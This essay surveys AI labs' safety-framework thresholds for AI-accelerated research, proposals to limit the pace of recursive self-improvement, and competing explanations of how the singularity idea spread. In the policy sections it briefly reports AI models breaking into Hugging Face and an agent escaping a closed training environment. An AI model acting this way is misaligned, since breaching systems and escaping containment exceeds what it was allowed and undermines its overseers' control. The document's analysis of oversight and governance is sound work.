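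Anthropic's (2026) change log for its Responsible Scaling Policy shows how hard the threshold was to define. In March 2025 the company set one threshold for a model that could fully automate entry-level AI research and another for a dramatic acceleration of progress. If a model crossed the first, Anthropic had to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing the wrong goals. In February 2026 the company decided that its newest model had not crossed the first threshold. It admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it liked, and two weeks later it replaced the whole policy.

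Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that there are now two ways to meet the threshold. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling in the pace of AI progress, meaning "as much progress in one year as one would see in two years" at the old pace.

At first, readers could take the second test to mean doubling researchers' productivity. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it meant doubling overall progress in AI capabilities. This is a far more demanding test. Cotra estimates that meeting it would take roughly a tenfold gain in researchers' productivity.

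Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) sets two levels for AI that speeds up AI research, neither defined by a number. A model reaches the first when Google has used it to speed up AI development, "resulting in AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates". It reaches the second when it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost.

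For most dangers, Google has to test conservatively, because outsiders may work much harder than its testers to bring out a model's abilities. But Google doesn't expect anyone to put much more effort into AI research than it does, so it can use its own rate of progress, alongside ordinary tests, as evidence of whether a model speeds up that research.

Once a model reaches either level, Google's staff must write a safety case, an argument from evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. They need it before releasing the model or using it in high-risk ways inside the company, but not to continue developing it. Google also recommends stronger protection for the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained neural network. A thief with enough computers could use a model at the second level to quickly reach much more dangerous capabilities.

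Google recommends very strong security at that level but stresses that the whole industry would have to adopt it. It may accept weaker security if that matches what other companies give similar models, so competition could lower the standard when it matters most. The review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the update an improvement but criticises Google for still relying on internal judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

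The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets High and Critical levels for AI self-improvement. A model is at the High level if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. The Critical level means fully automated AI research, indicated by either a superhuman AI scientist or a new generation of models arriving in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace lasting several months. Doubling the pace of progress would meet Anthropic's threshold but fall far short of OpenAI's Critical level.

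OpenAI will not deploy a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model at the Critical level also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. But *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that OpenAI never defined which safeguards would be good enough for the Critical level. Outside organisations had tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks, but not for self-improvement. The critique argues that independent evaluators should decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, because the companies have too much money at stake.

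OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026, after its models broke into Hugging Face. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to its computing costs.

### Anthropic meets its threshold

Anthropic was the first of the three to declare that it had met a threshold for accelerating progress. It was about to sell shares to the public, and it made the declaration in its prospectus for investors, which had to describe the risks. In the first version, filed on 26 October 2026, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that it had already missed one, and that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. In a third version, filed on 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future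 models and our overall rate of progress".

The day before, Anthropic had published the safety report for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2. The company did not think the model met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". That assessment covered only this model, so it does not contradict the company's statement about where it expected its research to go.

To meet the doubling test, progress must be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as in the fastest extended period it has seen without such help. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, so a doubling that came only from buying more chips or hiring more people would not count. The trend must also seem likely to bring further acceleration. Anthropic only has to "observe or expect" the doubling, and it relied on expecting it.

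METR's figure of 1.97 was close to the threshold for the observed part. Zinner notes that most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by mid-July.

Outsiders have almost no information with which to check the acceleration Anthropic expected. In the filing, Anthropic doesn't say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. Its redactions also kept METR from publishing some material, including forecasts for future models.

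There is still good reason to count expected progress, because benchmark scores show faster progress only after researchers have finished the work that produced it. A company that waits for the scores will take its precautions too late. But a test that relies on a company's private forecasts lets the company decide when it has met the threshold. In November Anthropic used that freedom to declare the threshold met earlier than the measurements required, and another company could use it to delay.

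Outsiders could see little change at first. Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision, and Anthropic said only that it was "evaluating the implications" and would publish more. Under its policy, Anthropic plans to record all critical AI development and use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by employees and AI systems, which it calls "eyes on everything". It also plans more security research and systematic tests of whether its models have the right goals. The policy includes stricter recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic wrote that it could not commit to following them on its own. Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to pause development, though it may choose to.

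Actual delays came on 30 November. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported Dario Amodei's disclosure that Anthropic had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The company also adopted a trial rule to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Amodei presented both as first steps towards a law he wanted, rather than as something the threshold required.

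These steps will probably slow progress very little. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote "AI 2027", estimated their effects in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). His model suggests that the six-week delay will hold back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of the research continues, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. The 14-day wait would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it throughout takeoff.

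### Governments take up the idea

Laws have so far mostly built on the companies' own policies. California requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but lets them choose the thresholds. In May 2026, OpenAI explained how its practices fit California's law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (OpenAI, 2026).

Official texts have also begun to describe the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. The second International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio and backed by more than thirty countries, came out in February 2026. It describes a dramatic acceleration through this loop as one plausible course for the years to 2030, along with a slowdown and steady progress. This is a much weaker claim than Vinge's, but it appears in a report that governments had asked for.

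In the United States, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would go much further. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, it would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow and place government evaluators inside AI companies. Vinge thought no government could hold this process back, but the draft would give the US government the legal power to try. Congress has not passed it, and only one Republican backs it. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so they would not apply until mid-2028 even if it became law at once. The AI Futures Project expects AI to replace the best human AI researchers before then, in 2027.

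In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the theory journal of China's Communist Party, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that advanced models already show signs of escaping human control, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay weakens the common claim that only Westerners worry about an intelligence explosion, though it doesn't commit the Chinese government to anything.

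### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei changed his position in September 2026, when he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers had to slow how fast they improved their models so that work on the risks could keep up. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside companies, having democratic governments and industry jointly control the pace, and holding talks with China.

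In November, Amodei (2026) made a more specific proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He called for a law with five parts, including a speed limit to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement. He objected to models building their successors, which then build their own successors, with no human involved or able to understand the process, and he thought AI might soon be able to do this. He did not want to ban companies from using AI to write code that filters their training data, which they have done for years.

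Amodei suggested a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait.

Such a wait stops the rounds of self-improvement from getting ever shorter, as they did in Yudkowsky's 1996 arithmetic. If each new generation has to wait 90 days before it can help build the next, at most about four rounds fit into a year. The maximum is six with a 60-day wait and 26 with Anthropic's 14-day wait. But the wait doesn't limit how much a model can improve in each round, so progress could still be very fast.

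Lifland estimated that a wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and covering every improvement, would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and AI that can do nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. He stressed that both figures were very uncertain. He liked the method but wanted a longer wait, because he doubted that anyone would know how to make superintelligent AI safe within a year or two.

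### Altman's limits

On the same day as Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that keeping people in control was the reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. They proposed that companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and loosen them as safety methods and human abilities improve. They also proposed that a company should have to show that its safeguards are good enough before passing each threshold.

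Altman and his chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already called for an international body that could slow AI development, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*. The new proposal added a measure of progress that OpenAI calls perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Better models have lower scores. A model that always gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of ten, as if it were choosing at random among ten words.

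Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI considers perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and it is convenient because companies can calculate it before they teach a model any particular job. But they would have to test their models on the same text and keep that text out of the training data. Perplexity is also a poor guide to how far a model surpasses people, because language models could predict text better than humans while they were still much worse at most office work. Altman and Brockman wanted the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which is closer to the real concern but harder to quantify.

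The proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies comply, or what would happen to a company that didn't. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since the proposal invites others to negotiate, but no company has to change what it does until someone chooses a number for the limit.

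In the podcast of 6 December in which he described humanity as "on the eve of the singularity", Altman said he thought companies would need "common limits" on how fast and how far AI could improve itself (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*). He called himself a natural-born accelerationist and said he regretted reaching this conclusion, but he was not very confident that people would be safe if somebody started full recursive self-improvement.

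Altman proposed limiting how intelligent AI becomes relative to people so that, in words Sanders quotes, "we can still understand and make good predictions about the future". Vinge had used the loss of this ability to define the singularity. Altman had announced that the singularity was about to arrive, but his limit would stop AI just short of Vinge's version of it. He didn't think the limit would have to last forever, because he expected people to become smarter too. Vinge had once hoped for something similar when he wrote about intelligence amplification.

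### Would competitors keep to a limit?

Vinge argued in 1993 that a ban would only give the advantage to whoever ignored it. Amodei still accepts much of this argument and considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. But a speed limit would be less restrictive than a ban, because companies could still build the technology and profit from it, only somewhat later.

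A limit is more plausible now than in 1993 because so few companies can build the most advanced models. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Governments would have to watch only a handful of companies and their data centres, whereas Vinge worried about advances that anybody might make.

Inspectors could also check whether companies follow some of the rules. Anthropic has given outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, and Amodei notes that a White House accord on superintelligence recommends similar steps for the whole industry. Evaluators with this access could see whether staff were using a new model for research during its waiting period. Lifland and his colleagues would rather limit the computing power companies use for AI research. Inspectors could check that limit by counting computers,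 without having to judge whether a safety case is convincing, which experts may dispute endlessly.

The companies may also have a shared interest in slowing down. Hassabis called their situation a prisoners' dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the others do. An agreement between such rivals needs penalties to hold. But if each company would prefer to slow down as long as the others did, each mainly needs proof that the others are slowing down. Recent statements fit this second case better. Altman and Elon Musk both welcomed Amodei's September essay, and Anthropic and Google each write that some precautions are worthwhile only if the whole industry adopts them. These statements are weak evidence, however, because a company can promise to slow down when everyone else does and keep racing in the meantime.

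Their business plans conflict with this. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals without recursive self-improvement and that it would not slow down alone. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but doubts that the industry should regulate itself. He points out that Amodei was calling for a slower race while Anthropic was winning it. This is a good reason to let someone else set the limit, but it doesn't show that the limit is a bad idea.

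Voluntary delays have been short so far. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for part of September after an AI agent escaped from a closed training environment. The company complained of "a real competitive cost". Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day it announced its delay. This shows that competitors can withstand a delay of a few weeks, but it is little evidence of whether they would accept a delay of a year.

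Competition with China is the hardest part of the problem. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China down. Lifland replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States was serious, then try to negotiate an international agreement. His plan relies far more on cooperation than Amodei's, but if China insisted on racing, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing.

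The faster AI is improving, the more tempting it is to cheat. If capabilities double every year, a company that secretly skips a two-month wait gains a lead of about 12 per cent. If they double every month, it gains a fourfold lead. Rivals would therefore find a limit easiest to keep before runaway improvement begins, but at that stage many of them still doubt that they need one.

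## Competing explanations of why the idea spread

In 1993 Vinge let anyone copy his paper for free, and by late 2026 members of the US Congress were drafting bills about the process it described. There are four main explanations for how the idea spread that far. They may all be partly true, but they predict different things about who took up the idea and when.

| Explanation | What we should find if it is right |
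|---|---|
| The argument was good and events confirmed it | Experts with no ties to the movement change their minds as the evidence improves |
| A small community had forums, donors and jobs to offer | The idea follows personal ties and grants, and weakens when the money stops |
| The idea appeals to people as a religion or ideology does | Believers hold on to it whatever happens, because it satisfies older hopes and fears |
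| Belief that superintelligence is inevitable starts a race to build it | Founders give inevitability as a reason before there is money to be made |

### Did events confirm it?

For AI researchers, the timing fits the first explanation fairly well. In 2009 the AAAI panel was sceptical about an intelligence explosion, and Selman later said that many researchers had changed their minds because of what deep learning could do. Hinton, who had built his career outside the singularity community, left Google in 2023 over his fears about AI.

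But this can't explain the idea's first twenty years. Thiel and the founders of DeepMind acted on their beliefs when DeepMind's program could not win a point at Pong. Nothing had confirmed Good's argument by 2010, so something else must have kept people interested until then.

Events have also confirmed some parts of the idea better than others. Machines now do intellectual work that most experts expected to take decades longer. It is harder to tell how much AI is driving its own improvement, which is what Good and Vinge cared about most. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the log perplexity of thirteen models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, using figures OpenAI had published. Log perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly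 seven times as fast.

Ordinary human work might explain much of that jump. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw doesn't insist on this explanation but thinks any alternative has to explain the jump better.

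The blogger nostalgebraist raises a similar doubt about Anthropic in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company started training them to reason at length, and nobody credited AI assistants for the change. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when they also began to improve about twice as fast. Perhaps Anthropic simply got the same one-off gain a year later.

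If both sceptics are right, progress sped up, but mostly because of people. METR judged that AI caused about four-fifths of Anthropic's acceleration, which is evidence against the sceptics, though outsiders can't see the documents METR based this on.

### Forums, donors and careers

Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues at Princeton asked how the AI safety community sustains itself. Their paper, *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), begins with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group that reads *Superintelligence*. The student finds online forums on the subject, chooses a career to reduce the risks from AI, and ends up building language models at a technology company.

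Ahmed and her colleagues traced the origins of effective altruism, the study of existential risk and AI safety, and examined four of the community's activities: online forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They concluded that several overlapping groups had merged into one "epistemic community", with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. The community's research gives new recruits something to join, and the recruits produce more research. Members take jobs in industry, universities and policy organisations, where they continue to influence how others think about AI.

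This fits much of the earlier history, including Thiel's introduction to DeepMind's founders and the institute's use of a blog to find recruits. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that prominent safety researchers credit Yudkowsky's writing with bringing them into the field. It also argues that by working outside universities, the community avoided some of academia's problems and perhaps also missed some of academia's strengths.

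The collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange in November 2022 was a partial test of how much the money mattered. His foundation's Future Fund, a major donor that had paid for many of the community's projects, closed when the exchange went bankrupt. If the idea had depended on that money, interest should have fallen. Instead, extinction from AI became a regular subject in the news within a year, and politicians in America and Europe turned to the community for advice. ChatGPT, the most visible evidence yet of AI's abilities, had come out in the same month as the bankruptcy. This favours the first explanation, though not conclusively, because Open Philanthropy was still making grants.

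A network of forums and grants also does not show that the people in it are wrong, since cancer researchers have conferences, donors and career advice too. To learn whether this community's beliefs depend unusually heavily on its structure, researchers would have to compare it with a similar one. The obvious candidate is the AI ethics community, which concentrates on the harms AI already causes, but Ahmed and her colleagues chose not to study it in depth.

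Their paper appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* on AI and power. The issue's editors, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, suggest that a different group of funders matters more. They think the power, wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what people can say in mainstream computer science publications (Hendrix, 2024, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, podcast introduction). Ahmed has since broadened her argument. According to UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, she sees familiar stories about AI as political artifacts that help shape what governments fund and how journalists describe new technology.

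### Religion and eugenics

People have long compared the singularity to religion, and some of the earliest to do so took the idea seriously. In Hanson's 1998 discussion, the novelist David Brin placed it in a long tradition of hopes for human transcendence. Most of these hopes were spiritual, but in the twentieth century some people hoped to reach a higher state through knowledge and skill. Brin called this "techno-transcendentalism", and his examples included Marxism, eugenics, nuclear power and space colonies. He noticed that people with such hopes often felt contempt for ordinary society, which can be unkind to nerds.

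Brin nevertheless thought a singularity very likely, because he found the alternative too awful to accept. Weapons of mass destruction were spreading so fast, he thought, that people would need to grow wiser quickly to survive them. This is a reason to want a singularity, not evidence that one is coming, and it is rather like the wishful thinking he had just described.

Damien Broderick, an Australian writer who called the singularity "the Spike", admitted that people had heard such prophecies before, in religious visions of the end of the world. He also regretted that the predicted dates fell so close to the millennium. But he worried that if people refused to analyse the idea because it sounded silly or frightening, they would lose any chance to influence what happened.

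Broderick passed on a warning from Anders Sandberg, who distinguished three versions of the singularity. In the first, people turn into something completely different. In the second, progress reaches its fastest point and begins to slow. The third is a date beyond which nobody can predict much. Sandberg considered the first the most dangerous because it was so overwhelming. He thought it led people to end discussions by declaring the future unknowable, much as believers appeal to the will of God, and could make them feel helpless.

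The religious studies scholar Robert Geraci developed the comparison in his 2010 book *Apocalyptic AI*. He found the pattern of Jewish and Christian apocalypses in popular books by Moravec and Kurzweil. Both men were unhappy with the limits of the present world and expected a new one, where people would live in purified bodies. They believed that evolution, rather than God, guaranteed that this world would come.

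The description of the singularity as a religious belief suits Kurzweil. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes a documentary in which he was asked whether God exists and answered, "Not yet." The description is less apt for people who expect nothing good from the singularity. Yudkowsky, for example, went from expecting a benevolent superintelligence to expecting a lethal one. Dread of the end of the world can be religious too, but if hope and dread both count as signs of religion, it is hard to say what would count against the theory.

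If people mainly wanted AI to save them from death, they should tend to predict that it will arrive shortly before they would otherwise die, but Armstrong and Sotala found no such pattern.

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR, and the philosopher Émile Torres give a more political account. Their acronym TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmists want intelligence to spread through the universe, "rationalism" here means the community around LessWrong, and longtermists put great weight on the distant future. Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* says they coined the acronym while Torres was editing a series of articles on eugenics.

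In a 2024 paper introduced by DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres argue that much of the motivation for making AGI a dominant goal in AI comes from values rooted in the twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics movement. There is a real historical link, since the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was also president of Britain's Eugenics Society. The later links are even clearer. Yudkowsky moved from the Extropians list to founding LessWrong, and effective altruists became the main donors to AI safety.

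But we can't infer much about what people want now from their shared intellectual ancestry. The TESCREAL label may be useful for tracing who read whom, but it covers both people who want to build AGI as soon as possible and people who want a worldwide halt, so it can't predict which side someone will take in the main argument about AI. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan describes the bundle as a loosely connected group of beliefs popular in Silicon Valley and asks whether the label is informative.

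The origin of an idea also doesn't settle whether it is true. Good's argument has the same gaps whether or not the person repeating it is a eugenicist. Many people who later took it seriously had never belonged to these movements or had rejected them. For example, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal published a warning about an intelligence explosion, with no promise of immortality.

### Belief in inevitability

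Fisher and Severini, who study government at Georgetown University, focus more on what people assume about history. They call people who expect AI to transform society "transformationalists", strong if they think this is inevitable and weak if they think it is likely. Some sceptics, such as Modis, make long-range forecasts with different curves, while others, such as the economist Daron Acemoglu, distrust such forecasts altogether.

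Fisher and Severini argue that technical knowledge can't settle most of this dispute. Everyone in it has to take a view on whether a machine can be intelligent, how far ahead people can sensibly predict, and whether technology will keep accelerating. The sceptics' assumptions can fail too. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to the growth of internet use and expected, as a rough guide only, that use would level off at about 72 per cent. About 92 per cent of Americans are now online.

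The belief in acceleration is older than computers. In 1904 the American historian Henry Adams announced a "Law of Acceleration", which he based on how quickly coal output doubled. He later extended it to human thought, and expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. His law is a problem for the explanation that the singularity idea spread because people find accelerating history irresistible. Adams made a similar prediction and even gave a date, but he did not inspire an institute or a company. The later idea spread when computers were visibly improving every year and a community wanted to do something about them.

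Fisher and Severini think many later writers found Kurzweil's talk of destiny embarrassing, so they dropped the word "singularity" but kept the assumptions behind it. Altman wrote in 2021 about "Moore's Law for everything" and called the future "unstoppable". In his 2023 book *The Coming Wave*, Suleyman offered more ordinary causes, such as demand, falling costs and the incentives of chief executives, but he still expected exponential growth that would be almost impossible to control.

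Bostrom is harder to classify. In 2009 he wrote that a posthuman future depended on technology continuing to develop and on superintelligence being feasible. He thought both conditions probably held but said neither was guaranteed, so Fisher and Severini count him as a weak transformationalist. They argue that stronger assumptions returned through the expert survey he used in *Superintelligence*, because about 68 per cent of the respondents had attended conferences that the survey's creators ran.

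The highly cited researchers in the survey, who were not recruited through a conference, gave a median date of 2050 for an even chance of human-level AI, ten years later than the median for the whole sample but still the middle of the century. If believers had produced the survey's result, leaving them out should have changed it much more. Bostrom also warned against reading too much into the survey. He concluded only that human-level AI had a fairly sizeable chance of arriving by mid-century, and might come much later. Fisher and Severini's summary that he considers it likely overstates his confidence.

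Their criticism also applies only to Bostrom's dates. Most of his argument is that if someone builds a superintelligence, it may have almost any goal, and people may be unable to correct it. Someone who doesn't expect the first superintelligence until 2400 could accept every step of that argument.

Fisher and Severini's most important claim is that if AGI does become inevitable, this will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe that it was. The early history of the AI companies supports this claim. In 2015, when there was no product to sell, Altman gave inevitability as a reason to start a laboratory.

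The belief explains much less about the race today. Amazon and Google invested in Anthropic for commercial reasons, and AI companies now have large revenues to protect. If everyone in the industry stopped believing in superintelligence, most of them would still have good reasons to build better models than their rivals. The race's leaders have not become complete fatalists either. Amodei and Altman have both asked for common limits on AI, which would be pointless if they thought nobody could slow it down.

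In January 2025, Fisher and Severini doubted that anyone could ever fully answer the questions behind the debate, but measurement can already help answer part of their question about acceleration. In their framing, technology accelerates if innovations grow faster than bottlenecks and stagnates if bottlenecks grow faster. Forecasters ask much the same question about AI software when they estimate whether *r* is above 1. They haven't settled it, but evidence such as METR's can change their estimates in a way that philosophy alone could not.

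### Donoho's rival account

David Donoho, a statistician at Stanford, thinks decades of talk about the singularity affected how people understood AI progress when it came. In *Data Science at the Singularity*, Donoho (2023) wrote that Kurzweil and Yudkowsky had "prepared the way" by spreading the idea in public for years, so a story about runaway machine intelligence was already available when ChatGPT surprised people. The critics had no story as gripping, and Donoho doubted that one could have spread equally well.

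This plausibly explains why journalists and politicians were so quick to talk about extinction. It doesn't show that they were wrong, since people who have heard about a danger for years will also be quicker to recognise it.

Donoho believed they were wrong because he explained the progress differently. In some fields, researchers now share their data, share their code and compete on a public leaderboard for a fixed task. When all three are nearly effortless, a researcher can rerun a rival's experiment within minutes of hearing about it, change something and post a better result. Thousands of people doing this improve the scores very quickly. Donoho called this combination "frictionless reproducibility", and thought progress slowed wherever one of the three was missing. Netflix's million-dollar contest to improve its film recommendations, for example, had shared data and a leaderboard, but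 competitors could not build on one another's code.

He considered deep learning itself almost incidental, and expected that some other method would have improved in much the same way if companies had put as much money and talent into it. He also proposed his own singularity, the moment when the effort needed to reproduce a result falls to zero.

Donoho expected any lab's achievement to spread everywhere very soon, and as of 2026 this has held up fairly well. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated on 3 December that the best downloadable model was 93 days behind the best closed one. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average gap since January at four months. Both figures compare published models, so they exclude any that the leading companies haven't released.

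But this is not quite the open exchange Donoho had in mind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the full information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires. People can download these models and build on them, but they can't repeat the work that produced them. The top four models in Mozilla's September ranking were all closed.

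Donoho has so far been wrong about scale. He thought that making models larger had worked through amazing luck and was unlikely to keep working in the same way for another decade, because training costs could not rise another hundredfold. Companies have kept spending, and OpenAI's models have recently improved faster. Even gw's sceptical account of that improvement includes a series of larger training runs.

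He also expected automated research to bring only "incremental bumps to performance" by making full use of ideas that humans had supplied. The solution of the Navier–Stokes problem is hard to describe that way.

Open sharing also cannot be the main cause of progress at companies that share so little. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's record of pretraining loss in December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and remarked that labs rarely release this kind of data. Donoho's account better fits the decade before ChatGPT, when researchers published most of their methods.

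Part of Donoho's argument still looks right. AI has advanced fastest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check an answer without human help. This progress follows the leaderboard loop he described, in which people try something, get a score and try again. Companies now run that loop privately, with AI systems competing instead of people.

### What word counts could show

Counting words might be a simple way to choose between these explanations. Google's Ngram Viewer, for example, charts how often a word or phrase appears in scanned books from each year. If "superintelligence" became common soon after 2014, Bostrom's book would be the likely cause, but if that happened only after 2022, ChatGPT would be a better candidate.

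The terms cause most of the difficulty. Mathematicians and physicists used "singularity" long before Vinge did, and "AGI" means adjusted gross income on American tax forms. "Intelligence explosion" is much less ambiguous, but it misses everyone who describes the same process as recursive self-improvement. Fisher and Severini cite a count of at least nine overlapping theories of the singularity even among futurists.

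Counting uses of the word "singularity" also doesn't separate believers from critics. Donoho used the word throughout a paper that rejects the AI singularity. *19 ways of looking at data science at the singularity* (2024) lists sixteen published discussions of that paper, including "The Singularity in Data and Computation-Driven Science". A simple search would count all of these as evidence that the idea was spreading.

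The same search would miss the open letter of 2015 and the extinction statement of 2023, because neither contains the word "singularity". This makes it especially hard to test Fisher and Severini's claim that writers dropped the vocabulary and kept the assumptions. If the word became rarer, that could mean people had abandoned the idea or renamed it. To find out, researchers would have to read a sample of texts from each period and record whether the writers expected AI to improve itself, how soon, and whether they thought anyone could stop it.
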